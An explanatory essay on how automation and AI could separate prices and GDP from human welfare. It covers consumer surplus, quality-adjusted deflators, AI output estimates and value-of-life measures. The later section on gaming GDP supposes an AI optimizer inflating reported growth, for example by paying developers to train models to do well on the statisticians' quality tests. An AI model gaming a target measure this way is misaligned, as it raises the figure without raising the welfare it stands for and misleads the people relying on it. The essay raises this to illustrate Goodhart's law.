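# Measuring human welfare when automation makes prices a poor guide to value

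## Why a falling price says little about value

Welfare is how well people's lives go for them. Governments cannot measure it directly, and they judge economic progress mainly by gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a quarter or a year. Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national accounts, warned the US Congress in 1934 that one could hardly infer a nation's welfare from its national income. The International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP 2026) quotes his warning and notes that the debate has continued since. The statisticians who compile national accounts routinely repeat the warning. The UN Statistics Division's *National accounts and its contribution to measuring well-being and sustainability*, a draft chapter for the 2025 edition of the international accounting rules, acknowledges that people still use GDP as an indicator of living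 standards.

Output has been a tolerable guide to welfare because the two have often risen together. Automation could weaken that link by pushing many prices towards zero, moving income from wages to the owners of machines, and directing more output to firms rather than households. Why these changes matter depends on what a price measures.

### Marginal and total value

Adam Smith, in *Of the Origin and Use of Money*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), observed that nothing is more useful than water, yet it buys almost nothing, while a diamond has little use and buys a great deal. Later economists resolved the puzzle by distinguishing the total value of all the water a person uses from its marginal value, the value of one more litre. Where water is plentiful, people have already met their urgent needs and use the next litre on the garden, and the price reflects the value of that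 litre. Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), made the same point with salt and tea. The English household in his example spent more on tea, but shipwrecked men with a few pounds of each to last a year would value the salt more.

Marshall also gave the gap between price and value a name, consumer surplus. It is the most a person would pay for a good minus what they actually pay. He imagined a man who would pay 20 shillings for a first pound of tea each year, 14 for a second, then 10, 6, 4, 3 and 2. At a market price of 2 shillings a pound, the man buys seven pounds. He pays 14 shillings for tea that is worth 59 to him, so his surplus is 45 shillings.

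Suppose people buy Q units of a good when its price is P = 10 − Q. At a price of 4, they buy 6 units and spend 24. Their surplus is the triangle between the demand curve and the price, ½ × 6 × 6 = 18. If automation cuts the price to 0.1, they buy 9.9 units and spend about 1, and their surplus rises to ½ × 9.9 × 9.9, or about 49. Spending has fallen by 96%, while their surplus has nearly tripled.

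Of that gain of 31, 23.4 is money buyers save on the first 6 units, and only 7.6 comes from the additional 3.9 units. Whether society also gains the 23.4 depends on why the price fell. If production became cheaper, society gains provided that someone uses the freed labour and materials for something else. If a monopolist lost market power, the money has only moved from its shareholders to its customers.

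A single observed price and quantity are not enough to determine the surplus. If demand were P = 100 − 16Q, buyers would still take 6 units at a price of 4 and spend 24, but their surplus would be 288 instead of 18. Marshall admitted that demand prices far from the customary price are guesswork, but he thought this mattered little in practice because economists mostly study small price changes. Automation may bring very large ones. Even then, the change in surplus is easier to estimate than its level. If purchases rise from 6 units to 9.9 as the price drops by 3.9, and nothing else has shifted demand, the gain is between 23.4 (6 × 3.9) and 38.6 (9.9 × 3.9). A wholly new good has no earlier price, so estimating the gain from it again depends on guesses about demand at unobserved prices.

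People want only a limited amount of a good, even when it is free. Marshall supposed that a person who buys 10 pounds of tea a year at 2 shillings a pound might use no more than 30 pounds if tea cost nothing. The first few pounds would still be worth as much to that person as before, even though the thirtieth would be worth almost nothing.

### GDP, real GDP and the deflator

GDP is the sum of household consumption, investment, government purchases, and exports minus imports. Statisticians count only final goods. They leave out the flour a baker uses up, because the price of the bread already includes it, but they count the baker's new oven as investment.

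Money GDP rises when prices rise, so statisticians divide it by a price index, called a deflator, to get real GDP, which measures the quantity of output. If spending grows by 5% and prices by 3%, real GDP grows by about 1.9%. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes two such indexes, which use different methods but produce nearly the same results. Both cover the prices of goods and services produced in the United States, according to BEA's *Quick Guide* (2021).

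In the example above, an accurate deflator corrects for the fall in price. The price has fallen to one fortieth of its old level, so spending of 0.99 becomes 39.6 at the old prices, compared with 24 before. Real output of the good therefore rises by 65%, the same as the number of units. If the statisticians missed the price cut, they would report a 96% fall. But the correct figure of 65% measures volume, and it matches neither the growth in consumer surplus (172%) nor the growth in the good's total value to its buyers (19%, from 42 to 50). No deflator helps when a good is free from the start, because zero spending divided by any price index is zero.

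Real GDP also weights each good by its share of spending, and that share tends to shrink when a good becomes very cheap. The economist Diane Coyle, citing William Nordhaus, reports in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) that an hour of comfortable reading light took three hours of labour to pay for in the mid-nineteenth century and less than half a second by the late twentieth. Electricity generation is now about 2% of British GDP, and printing 0.5%, but losing electricity would leave Britain far more than 2% worse off.

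### How automation can part prices from welfare

Light is an old example of a good becoming nearly free, and digital services are a current one. Avinash Collis argues in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI* that GDP was always a measure of production, and that its correlation with welfare breaks down for services that cost nothing to copy and that firms often give away. Prices for a given level of AI performance have been falling fast, but it is still a forecast that most legal advice, tuition or software will become nearly free too. Prices for computers and related equipment, which AI depends on, had been falling but rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, as Baker reported in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026).

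Automation can also make prices a worse guide to welfare by reducing what workers earn. Market demand reflects only the wants that people can pay for. If a clerk loses her job and stops going to the dentist, demand for dentistry falls, and its price may fall too, even though her teeth are no healthier. Workers' share of American business income has declined for decades. It was 66.2% at the end of 1960 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*) and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. The latest official figure is 52.8%, for the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*), which is the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*).

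Most of that decline came before generative AI, and a smaller share of a larger total can still mean higher pay. There is less evidence on AI itself. The *Economic Policy Framework* from the AI company Anthropic (2026) cites American data in which employment has grown more slowly for entry-level workers in the most exposed occupations. A general loss of purchasing power among people whose work AI can do is still a forecast.

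Finally, a growing share of transactions may serve firms and machines. American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). The first official estimate put growth at 3.4%, with business investment rising at a 12.7% rate and investment in information-processing equipment at 37.4%, while housing investment fell by 3.3% (Wiseman, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026). Rainey writes in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026) that data centres squeezed out home building, and Baker mentions widespread reports of businesses that could not find construction workers.

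If one software agent buys data from another and uses it up in making something for sale, statisticians treat the data like a baker's flour, and the purchase adds nothing further to GDP. They treat a data centre like the baker's oven, counting it in full in the period when it is built, whether or not it ever produces anything a household wants. Such investment may well benefit people later, and household spending was growing briskly too, at 3.8%. The figures show that firms are investing heavily, but they are not evidence of an economy in which machines trade mainly with one another, which is still conjecture.

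GDP understates what people gain from nearly free goods, but it overstates the gain when workers lose wages or output never reaches households. Because these biases run in opposite directions, a single correction factor will not fix them.

### Growth of 15% with unemployment of 12%

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modelled how far growth and wages could diverge in the United States by 2030. In their model, firms assign each task in the economy to labour or capital, whichever is cheaper. The tasks complement one another, so when AI makes a task such as contract review cheap, the work that only people can do becomes the bottleneck and its pay rises. People who lose cognitive jobs (management, professional, sales and office work) need time to find work elsewhere. In the extreme scenario, AI has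 reached about half of today's cognitive tasks by 2030, more than doubles productivity on them, does 90% of that work without a person, and creates no new tasks for people.

| Outcome in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth over the year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP, relative to no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
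| Wages in cognitive occupations, relative to no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations, relative to no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income, relative to no AI | – | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income, relative to no AI | – | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |

In the extreme case, GDP is a third higher than it would have been, but workers as a group receive almost the same total income because their share of GDP falls from 60% to 45% (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60). Nearly all the gain goes to the owners of capital. Among workers, the wage bill of the cognitive occupations is 31% lower, and that of all other occupations is higher by nearly the same amount. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore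 the cognitive workers' income and leave everyone else more than 20% ahead. The growth rate of 15.4% would be the same with or without this transfer.

A milder variant in the same paper is in some ways more troubling. AI is only as capable as in the substantial scenario, but it mostly replaces people, displaced workers are slow to find jobs, and the supply of capital responds weakly. GDP is 7.2% higher, but total labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of what GDP would be without AI. Compensating the cognitive workers would use up 84% of the gain.

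Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios and do not offer them as predictions. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language version of the work, reports that some economists who reviewed it saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others felt the modest one understates what the data already show. The model also leaves out the value of AI that people use at home for their own purposes, most of which lies outside GDP. A knowledge worker in the extreme scenario might have lost her salary and gained an excellent free tutor for her children, and GDP would measure neither change well.

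### What may stay scarce

Cheap cognitive work would not make everything cheap. Automation cannot add land within reach of a given city, so when services become nearly free, people can spend the savings on bidding more for housing, and part of the gain passes to landowners. If a household spends 5% of its budget on services that become free and half on rent, a 10% rise in rent takes back the entire saving, and the household gains only from using the free services more. Higher energy prices could also absorb some of the savings for as long as demand from data centres grows faster than supply. The high energy prices of 2026 are poor evidence of this, though, because Wiseman attributes them to the fighting with Iran.

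People want status goods partly because others lack them, so these goods necessarily stay scarce. Only a tenth of homes, for example, can be in the most desirable tenth. Marshall considered the desire for wealth as display the chief bane of the well-to-do. Human attention is also limited, by the length of the day. In the Bennett School of Public Policy essay, Coyle predicts that value will shift towards human relationships and authenticity as machine output becomes almost limitless. Similarly, pay outside the cognitive occupations rises 34% in the extreme scenario. Anthropic gives the example of a nurse, whose charting AI may take over but whose patients it cannot bathe. Higher pay for such work benefits the nurse but makes care more expensive for anyone who has to pay for it out of a shrinking salary.

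### The rival measures and how to game them

Some economists would keep GDP but improve its price indexes and add entries for what the accounts leave out. Others use the value of a statistical life (VSL), the rate at which people trade money against small changes in their risk of death, to infer what people's lives are worth to them. Researchers can also estimate consumer surplus directly by finding people's willingness to accept (WTA), the smallest payment for which they would give up something they have. Wellbeing surveys measure life satisfaction by asking people to rate their life as a whole, usually from 0 to 10. Followers of the economist Amartya Sen assess capabilities, which are people's real freedoms to do or be things, such as to be well nourished. In time-use surveys, people record what they did through a day and sometimes how they felt.

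Each of these is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what matters. An optimizer is any agent, such as a finance ministry or an AI system, that searches for ways to raise a given measure. Gaming means raising the measure without raising the welfare it stands for. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

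An optimizer told to maximize spending on the good in the earlier demand curve would game that target by raising the price from 0.1 to 5, perhaps by granting one seller an exclusive licence. Buyers would then take 5 units and spend 25, the most this demand curve allows, and their surplus would drop from 49 to 12.5. Real GDP is harder to game in this way, because the number of units falls from 9.9 to 5, but only if the statisticians have measured the price correctly.

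## Correct the prices and keep GDP

National accountants can accept most complaints about GDP and still keep it because, they argue, it measures production well. Statisticians can add up what firms produce, what people and firms earn, or what buyers spend. The three totals should agree, so an error in one tends to show. Statisticians work largely from sales, payroll and tax records that others can audit, and they publish every quarter, soon enough for a central bank to act on the figure. Production is also a sensible starting point for measuring welfare. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, defends real GDP per person by arguing that people value much of what it counts, such as food, clothing, health care and housing.

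On this view, statisticians should keep GDP and repair its faults. Better deflators would account for falling prices and rising quality, and satellite accounts, which are published beside the main accounts, would cover what the main ones leave out. Riley (2025), in *It’s Time to Modernize Measures of Growth*, describes one such repair. British productivity growth slowed after the 2008 financial crisis, and part of the slowdown was in telecommunications. When Richard Heys and colleagues allowed for better quality, they found that telecoms prices had fallen sharply, so the industry's output had grown faster than the statistics showed. This and other improvements in method reduced the estimated slowdown by a quarter of a percentage point.

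### Free services and AI in the 2025 rules

The System of National Accounts (SNA) is the international rulebook for these statistics. The 2025 edition is the first revision since 2008, and the IMF's *SNA and BPM Implementation Plan* (2026) gives 2029–30 as the target for countries to adopt it. The revision should help statisticians show how income differs between households, which the IMF's *2025 SNA / BPM7* (2026) presents as a way to look beyond averages. Tables of these differences would show if office workers lost income during a boom.

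*Digitalisation*, the United Nations' draft SNA chapter on digital products, accounts for free services through the revenue that funds them. A search engine sells advertising to a shoe company, which recovers the cost in the price of its shoes, so household spending on shoes includes the cost of the search engine. By the accountants' definition, no production is missing. But the amount counted depends on what advertisers pay, and it would be the same if users valued the search engine ten times as highly.

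The draft also allows countries to publish an extended account in which households consume these services directly, valued at their production cost. Riley mentions preliminary British research that treats households as producers of their own digital leisure, with social media as an input, and values that leisure at 8% of GDP. Some economists would go further and add what free goods are worth to their users, an approach known as GDP-B.

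The drafters accept that a new free product can lower the true cost of living. If it replaces something people used to buy, statisticians can measure the saving. They can't make that comparison for a smartphone feature that lets people do something they could never do before. The drafters exclude effects that would require "hard-to-justify assumptions" to measure, because they want results that other statisticians could replicate. This approach omits much of what people gain from digital services but makes GDP harder to manipulate.

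The draft classifies AI systems as a special type of software and encourages countries to report investment in them separately. If a company builds an AI system for its own use, statisticians normally value the investment at what the system cost to build. If the system later improves with use, they record no further investment.

### How statisticians price a better product

Deflators have to allow for changes in what a given sum of money buys. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* gives the example of dresses that sold for $5.98 in the 1920s. A statistician who tracked only the price would have recorded no change, but $5.98 bought a plaid gingham dress in 1922, a silk and wool one with embroidered sleeves in 1925, and an all-silk one with a more ornate cut in 1928.

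The draft SNA chapter recommends hedonic regression, which uses the models on sale to estimate how much each characteristic adds to the price. Suppose laptops with twice the memory cost 10% more than otherwise similar ones. If a new laptop has twice the memory of the model it replaces and sells for the same price, statisticians record a price fall of about 9%. The economics blog Conversable Economist notes that the American price index for computers fell by three-quarters between 2005 and 2018. Shoppers did not pay three-quarters less, and few would have wanted a 2005 computer in 2018 even at a quarter of its original price.

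Statisticians then combine the price changes of many goods. In a chained index, they compare each period with the one before it, weight the goods by what people were spending on them at the time, and multiply the successive changes together. The BEA uses a chained Fisher index for American GDP, in which each period's change is the geometric mean of two estimates, one using the earlier period's weights and the other using the later period's.

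### AI output that grew 24-fold in a year

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, applied these tools to AI in the United States. They started with the electricity that data centres use, estimated how many hours of chip time it could power, and multiplied those hours by the rent for each type of chip. Spending on AI computing grew more than 140% a year, from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Computing capacity grew even faster, more than tripling each year, because newer chips do more work per dollar.

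AI companies reveal little about how they use this capacity. Korinek and McKelvey assumed that half goes to inference (running finished models for users) and half to training new models and other research.

Suppliers usually charge for inference by the token, a fragment of text roughly the size of a word. Korinek and McKelvey grouped models into tiers by performance, found the cheapest model in each tier, and chained the monthly price changes into a Fisher index. A new top tier entered the index only in the month after it appeared, so its arrival could not move the index by itself. At constant performance, the price per token fell by about 97% a year. But the models' answers to test questions grew about 2.2 times longer each year, so the price of a comparable answer fell by about 94% a year.

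Spending on inference in 2024 was 2.45 times the 2023 level. With prices at a sixteenth, the quantity rose about 39-fold (2.45 × 16). For training, Korinek and McKelvey used an earlier estimate that the computing needed to reach a given performance falls by about two-thirds a year. Combined with the growth in computing capacity, this implied that training output grew nearly ninefold. They estimated that quality-adjusted AI output, including both inference and training, grew by 2,290% in 2024 and 2,271% in 2025, or about 24-fold each year.

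These totals are sensitive to the formula. The 2,290% is the simple average of the growth rates for inference and training. A single Fisher index comparing the two years, with the same equal split of spending, would give about 1,750%.

Korinek and McKelvey also propose a separate account for what they call AI GDP. They imagine all data centres and AI laboratories on an island, with every person on the mainland. The island sells AI services to the mainland and buys electricity and human labour from it. AI GDP is what the island produces minus what it buys, and the rest of the economy's output is human GDP. In 2025 the island produced $110 billion of training, which counts as investment in models, and $164 billion of AI services. It bought $23 billion of electricity and labour, leaving an AI GDP of $251 billion, about the revenue of the American passenger airlines. Adjusted for quality, AI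 GDP grew by 2,600% in 2024 and 2,658% in 2025.

Little of this appears in ordinary GDP, because most AI output is an ingredient in other products, as flour is in bread. The quality gains raise real GDP only if they lead to more or better final goods. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the gains had reached final goods, real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. They treat these figures as an upper bound and do not argue that mismeasured AI is distorting headline growth much today.

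### Why higher scores need not mean more value

At 2023 prices, Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP for 2025 is $31 trillion, more than the roughly $28 trillion the entire American economy produced in 2023. Nobody would have paid $31 trillion for the AI services of 2025, and most of the use happened only because the price had collapsed.

Their data are much less informative about how much buyers benefited. Buyers spent about $18.5 billion on inference in 2023, so a 94% price cut saved them about $17 billion on the amount they were already using. If every extra token they used in 2024 had been worth its 2023 price to them, the gain would have been about $670 billion. The true gain would lie between these two figures if demand had not changed, but demand almost certainly had changed, as people found new uses for AI.

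Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between test scores and economic usefulness is uncertain, and that people often use powerful models for simple tasks. Other constraints in a business can also limit the benefit. If a law firm's partners can review only 20 draft contracts a day, a system that produces 300 a day for the same price is worth little more to them than one that produces 20. Conversable Economist similarly says that speed and power may be very valuable up to some level and much less valuable beyond it.

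Prices can also understate AI's value to users. Some users would pay far more than the price for the help they get, and AI companies give much of that help away. Korinek and McKelvey's method at least includes free use, because it starts from electricity instead of sales.

Economists had a similar argument about the internet. Several studies concluded that the statistics missed some of its benefits, but not enough to explain the slowdown in productivity growth. Korinek and McKelvey think AI could turn out differently. A search engine is useful only when a person spends time on it, which limits how much output it can add, whereas AI might do the whole job. This is still a forecast, and their 24-fold figure is not evidence for it.

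### Food and string quartets

Better deflators would fix errors in prices, but GDP can mislead even when every price is right. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) imagine an economy that produces only food until someone invents the string quartet. Productivity grows by 5% a year in farming and 1% in music. As food becomes plentiful, people want little more of it, and they move their work and spending towards music.

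Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. Industries with slow productivity growth tend to take up a growing share of the economy. Growth in chained real GDP is the average of the two productivity growth rates, weighted by spending, so it starts at 5% and falls towards 1%, whereas it would stay at 5% in an economy without quartets.

A numerical example shows how large the gap can become. Suppose c units of either food or music give people welfare of c / (1 + c), which approaches 1 but never reaches it, and total welfare is the sum from the two goods. At the start, a day's work produces either 1 unit of food or a quarter of a unit of music. People divide their work between the two to maximize total welfare.

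| Years since the first quartet | Food's share of spending | GDP growth with quartets | Real GDP with quartets | Real GDP, food only | Welfare with quartets | Welfare, food only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5.0% | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 47% | 2.9% | 7 | 11 | 1.02 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 16% | 1.6% | 20 | 132 | 1.32 | 0.99 |

After a century, real GDP is more than six times as high in the world without music, but its people are worse off. They eat 132 units of food, and more food would barely benefit them. The people with quartets eat 21 units and listen to a little over half a unit of music. They could also have eaten 132 units by moving all the musicians back to farming, but they preferred to have some music and less food.

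The problem remains even if GDP is meant to measure only production, not welfare, because the economy with quartets can produce everything the other one can, and music as well, yet its real GDP is lower. A national accountant might fairly answer that each year's growth rate is correct, and that nobody compares a country with an imaginary version of itself that lacks music. The error comes from chaining a hundred of those rates together and treating the result as a rise in living standards. If AI made productivity grow much faster in some industries than in others, a similar error could build up in much less than a century.

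The example works because people become satiated with food and what they want changes as they grow richer. Economists call preferences homothetic when richer people buy the same goods as poorer people in the same proportions. Chained indexes track welfare reliably only if preferences are homothetic and stable. In the example they are not homothetic. One unit of food is better than a tenth of a unit each of food and music (0.50 against 0.18), but when both quantities are a hundred times larger, the order reverses (0.99 for 100 units of food against 1.82 for 10 units of each good).

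### What better price indexes can repair

*Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks* (Baqaee and Burstein, 2021) shows how to correct for preferences that change with income, age or fashion. A chained index weights the price changes of the 1950s by what people bought in the 1950s. But today's consumers are older and richer and spend more on health care, so for them the price of health care matters more throughout the period. Baqaee and Burstein therefore weight past price changes by what people with today's preferences would have bought.

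They applied this to American productivity, meaning output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. Productivity grew by 60% between 1947 and 2014, and would have grown by 78% if the mix of industries had stayed as it was in 1947. If the mix changed only because of higher incomes and changing tastes, the growth that matters for welfare was 47%. On that assumption, Baumol's cost disease reduced growth by 31 percentage points, compared with 18 in the standard figures. The correction is smaller the more people changed their spending in response to relative prices.

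Their measure is the increase in resources that people at the start would have needed to be as well off as people at the end. In the numerical example with quartets, people in year 0 would have needed 8.2 times as much labour to match the welfare of year 100, far less than the 20-fold rise in real GDP. By the same measure, a century of growth with food alone is equivalent to only a 3.9-fold increase, so the world with quartets now ranks higher. But this calculation requires knowing the welfare formula, including how much people who have never heard music would value it. Baqaee and Burstein set that problem aside. They assume that statisticians already have the right prices and quantities, and they do not correct for new goods, unmeasured quality or things outside the market such as leisure.

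In *Measuring Growth in Consumer Welfare with Income-Dependent Preferences*, Jaravel and Lashkari (2023) compare what richer and poorer households buy at the same date to infer how spending changes as people grow richer, so they don't have to specify a formula. Between 1955 and 2019, prices rose by about 700% for the highest-income American households and 875% for the lowest-income. Households in 1955 were poorer and spent more of their money on necessities, which were relatively cheap at the time. The standard method therefore understates their consumption, measured at 2019 prices, by 11.5%, and correcting it lowers estimated annual growth from 2.07% to 1.89%.

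The result depends on which year's prices are used as the standard. At 1955 prices, the correction raises measured growth instead, because luxuries have since become relatively cheaper and more people can afford them. Jaravel and Lashkari also assume that preferences are stable, and that people who differ only in income would buy the same things if their incomes were equal.

Their method cannot value something that nobody could buy. Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* quotes an example from Trammell and Jones. Nathan Rothschild, the richest person in the world in the 1830s, died in 1836 of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today. No survey of what rich and poor households bought at the time could have revealed the value of antibiotics. Trammell and Jones propose inferring such gains from what people will pay to reduce their risk of death.

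### How to raise GDP without helping people

A finance ministry that wanted higher reported growth could press for generous quality adjustment instead of falsifying data as some governments have. Suppose households spend 0.1% of GDP on AI subscriptions in each of two years, and statisticians adopt a deflator that falls by 94% from the first year to the second. With a Fisher index and annual weights, this would add about 0.8 percentage points to real GDP growth. Updating the weights every quarter would cut the addition to about 0.3 points. Subscribers receive the same service either way. An AI system with the same target might go further and pay developers to train their models to do well on the tests that statisticians use to define quality.

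GDP also rises when people start paying for work that used to be unpaid. If two parents each pay the other $200 a week to look after their children, GDP rises by $20,800 a year, even if the children get the same care as before. A government could do this on a large scale by subsidizing paid childcare but not parents who stay at home, although some parents would welcome the chance to take a job. It could also favour a subscription encyclopedia over one written by volunteers. The draft SNA chapter leaves the volunteers' work out of GDP, so the switch would look like growth. Automation can have the opposite effect. Someone who plans a holiday with a free chatbot instead of paying a travel agent may lower GDP while getting a better holiday.

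An optimizer could use sales between machines to inflate GDP only where those sales count as investment. Under the draft chapter, a software licence for less than a year is an input that the buyer uses up, while a longer one is normally an asset. If one company's AI agent pays another's $1 million for software, the payment adds nothing to GDP under a six-month licence but adds $1 million under a two-year licence. An optimizer could therefore raise GDP by lengthening any number of licences. It could also have companies spend $1 billion training models that nobody would ever use, and statisticians would normally record that spending as investment.

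Net domestic product, which subtracts the loss in value of assets as they age, would remove some of this false growth. The United Nations (2024) recommended it as the conceptually preferable measure of growth, for use alongside GDP. Net domestic product would eventually subtract the full value of the useless models, at a rate that depends on how long statisticians assume they will last. The draft chapter suggests a long life for AI programs that learn from experience.

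Companies can also change a country's GDP by moving assets on paper. The IMF lists Ireland's 26% GDP growth in 2015 as a case involving intellectual property that companies can move between countries. When multinationals transferred such assets to Ireland, the income from them began to count as Irish production. Much of that income belonged to foreign shareholders, so GDP growth overstated how much better off Irish households became that year.

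## Infer welfare from what people pay to stay alive

Trammell and Jones start from the fact that someone who dies loses everything that made life worth living, whether or not it had a price. What people give up to avoid death is therefore evidence of how good their lives are, including the parts that GDP doesn't measure.

Economists use the value of a statistical life (VSL) to measure what people pay to stay alive, and they usually estimate it from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. Faster, Please! gives the example of workers who want $1,000 more a year to take a job that kills one more worker in every 10,000. Ten thousand such workers would together receive an extra $10 million, and on average one more of them would die. The VSL is therefore $10 million, though none of them has agreed to die for that sum. Governments use the VSL to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, and the US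 Department of Transportation set it at $13.7 million in 2024.

People pay more for safety when their lives are better, but also when they have plenty of money and gain little from spending another dollar. Using the value of a statistical life (VSL) to measure welfare therefore requires separating the two causes.

### The formula

A person's lifetime utility, W, is all the welfare she expects from the rest of her life, on a scale where death counts as zero. The marginal utility of her spending, m, is the welfare she would get from one more dollar. If W is 1,000 and m is 0.0001, a 1 in 10,000 risk of death lowers her expected welfare by 0.1 units, and so does losing $1,000. She will therefore pay up to $1,000 to avoid the risk, which makes her VSL $10 million. This equals W divided by m, so W = VSL × m.

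Nobody can observe m, but economists can infer how fast it changes from the way people save. She can spend a dollar today, or lend it at interest rate i and spend 1 + i dollars next year. She also cares somewhat less about welfare that is a year away, and ρ, her rate of time preference, measures how much less. If saving were the better option, she would save more until the two were equally good. At that point m must be changing at a rate of about ρ − i a year, a condition known as the Euler equation. With an interest rate of 4.7% and time preference of 1%, the welfare from an extra dollar shrinks by 3.7% a year. Combining the two steps gives the formula that Trammell and Jones use:

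growth in lifetime utility = growth in VSL + rate of time preference − interest rate

She might also die before she can spend her savings. Trammell and Jones assume that savers can buy annuities, which pay survivors just enough extra to make up for this risk. Without annuities, estimated growth would be about one percentage point a year higher.

The formula needs no deflator. If all prices and incomes double, a dollar buys half as much, so m halves while the VSL in dollars doubles, and W stays the same. Trammell and Jones estimate that the American VSL grew in the 1940s by 10.6% a year in dollars and 5.2% after inflation. The interest rate was 1.5% before inflation and −3.9% after it. The dollar figures and the inflation-adjusted figures both give growth in lifetime utility of 10.1% a year, and any other deflator would give the same result, however inaccurate it was.

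The method also needs no list of goods, because antibiotics, clean air, political freedom and string quartets all add to what a person would lose by dying. In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, an earlier essay on the same idea, Trammell assumes almost nothing about how spending produces welfare, and lets tastes, habits and products change from year to year. But he has to assume that people judge risks and plan their saving reasonably well.

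### American welfare since 1940

For the years from 1940 to 1980, Trammell and Jones took their VSL figures from Costa and Kahn (2021), who made an estimate for every tenth year by a consistent method. The series covers men aged 18 to 30 with at least some high-school education. Trammell and Jones joined it to the Department of Transportation's figure for 2024. For the interest rate they used the return on Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government, plus one percentage point, because investors accept a low return on bills in exchange for safety and easy resale. Preliminary slides by Trammell and Jones break the result down by period:

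| Period | Growth in VSL | Time preference | Interest rate | Growth in lifetime utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 10.6% | 1% | 1.5% | 10.1% |
| 1950–1960 | 3.2% | 1% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| 1960–1970 | 11.5% | 1% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| 1970–1980 | 9.6% | 1% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4% | 1% | 4.9% | −0.5% |
| 1940–2024 | 6.0% | 1% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

Growth of 2.3% a year for 84 years is about a sevenfold rise. Assuming instead that the value of a statistical life rises in line with income gives about a fivefold rise. Trammell and Jones's June 2026 working paper estimates that welfare may have risen more than fivefold, whereas standard methods show it doubling. Those methods apply a fixed welfare formula to real consumption, often the logarithm of annual spending divided by $1,000. Someone who spends $8,000 a year gets log 8, and someone who spends $64,000 gets log 64, which is exactly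 twice as much.

The scale counts death as zero, so a sevenfold rise does not mean that people are seven times as happy. If people thought a life rated 4 out of 10 was no better than death, a move from 4.5 to 7.5 would be a sevenfold rise, from 0.5 to 3.5 points above death. The figure is still hard to believe because, taken literally, it implies that an American in 2024 would accept an 85% chance of dying at once rather than live as Americans did in 1940.

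The timing of the gains is also odd. Estimated lifetime utility had risen 8.7-fold by 1980, but it has since fallen by about a fifth, despite the arrival of the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone. A method meant to capture new goods should probably show some benefit from these. The fall may result from joining figures for young men to an official figure for everyone. Trammell doubts that extending the series this way can teach us much, since different ways of estimating the VSL give such different values.

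The rise in the 1940s, about 2.7-fold, is suspect for another reason. It happened largely because interest rates were far below inflation. The Federal Reserve held rates down for much of that decade to help pay for the war, and rationing left households with less to buy, so the interest rate was a poor guide to how people valued an extra dollar. The same table gives a 2.5-fold rise from 1950 to 2024.

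Over 84 years, each percentage point in the inputs multiplies or divides the final answer by about 2.3. In the calculation that ties the VSL to income, using the Treasury bill rate gives a 12-fold rise in lifetime utility. Adding one point to that rate gives the fivefold rise, adding two gives a doubling, and adding three gives no change. If the right rate is four points above the bill rate, Trammell and Jones find that lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940. Four points is not an extreme assumption for a household that pays credit card interest. The rate of time preference matters just as much, and nobody can observe it directly.

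Trammell suggests several explanations for the gap between his results and the usual ones. Welfare may have grown faster than economists think, or the VSL more slowly. Young men may once have underestimated the dangers of coal mining and later demanded more pay only because they knew more. Or savers may have kept preparing for a disaster that never came, which would have held interest rates down. He takes his findings as slight evidence for each explanation, because the gap is so large that no single one seems enough. That seems a fair reading. The formula gives good reason to suspect that standard methods miss large gains, but the data are too poor to show how large those gains are.

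### The Jones and Klenow index

Jones had earlier worked with Klenow on a more conventional measure. Their paper *Beyond GDP?* (2010, final version 2016) combines consumption, leisure, inequality and mortality into one number. They imagine someone who will live a whole life in a given country without knowing in advance whether he will be rich or poor, how much he will work or how long he will live. The country's score is the share of American consumption at which he would find a random life in the United States equally attractive.

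In the simplest version of the index, lifetime utility is e × (u + log c + v − ½s²), where e is life expectancy, c is average consumption, v is the value of leisure and s² measures inequality in consumption. Inequality lowers the total because an extra dollar adds less to a rich person's welfare than to a poor person's. The constant u sets how much better a typical year of life is than death. Jones and Klenow chose it so that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American was worth $6 million, in line with published estimates of the VSL. They therefore need the level of the VSL at one date, whereas Trammell and Jones need its growth.

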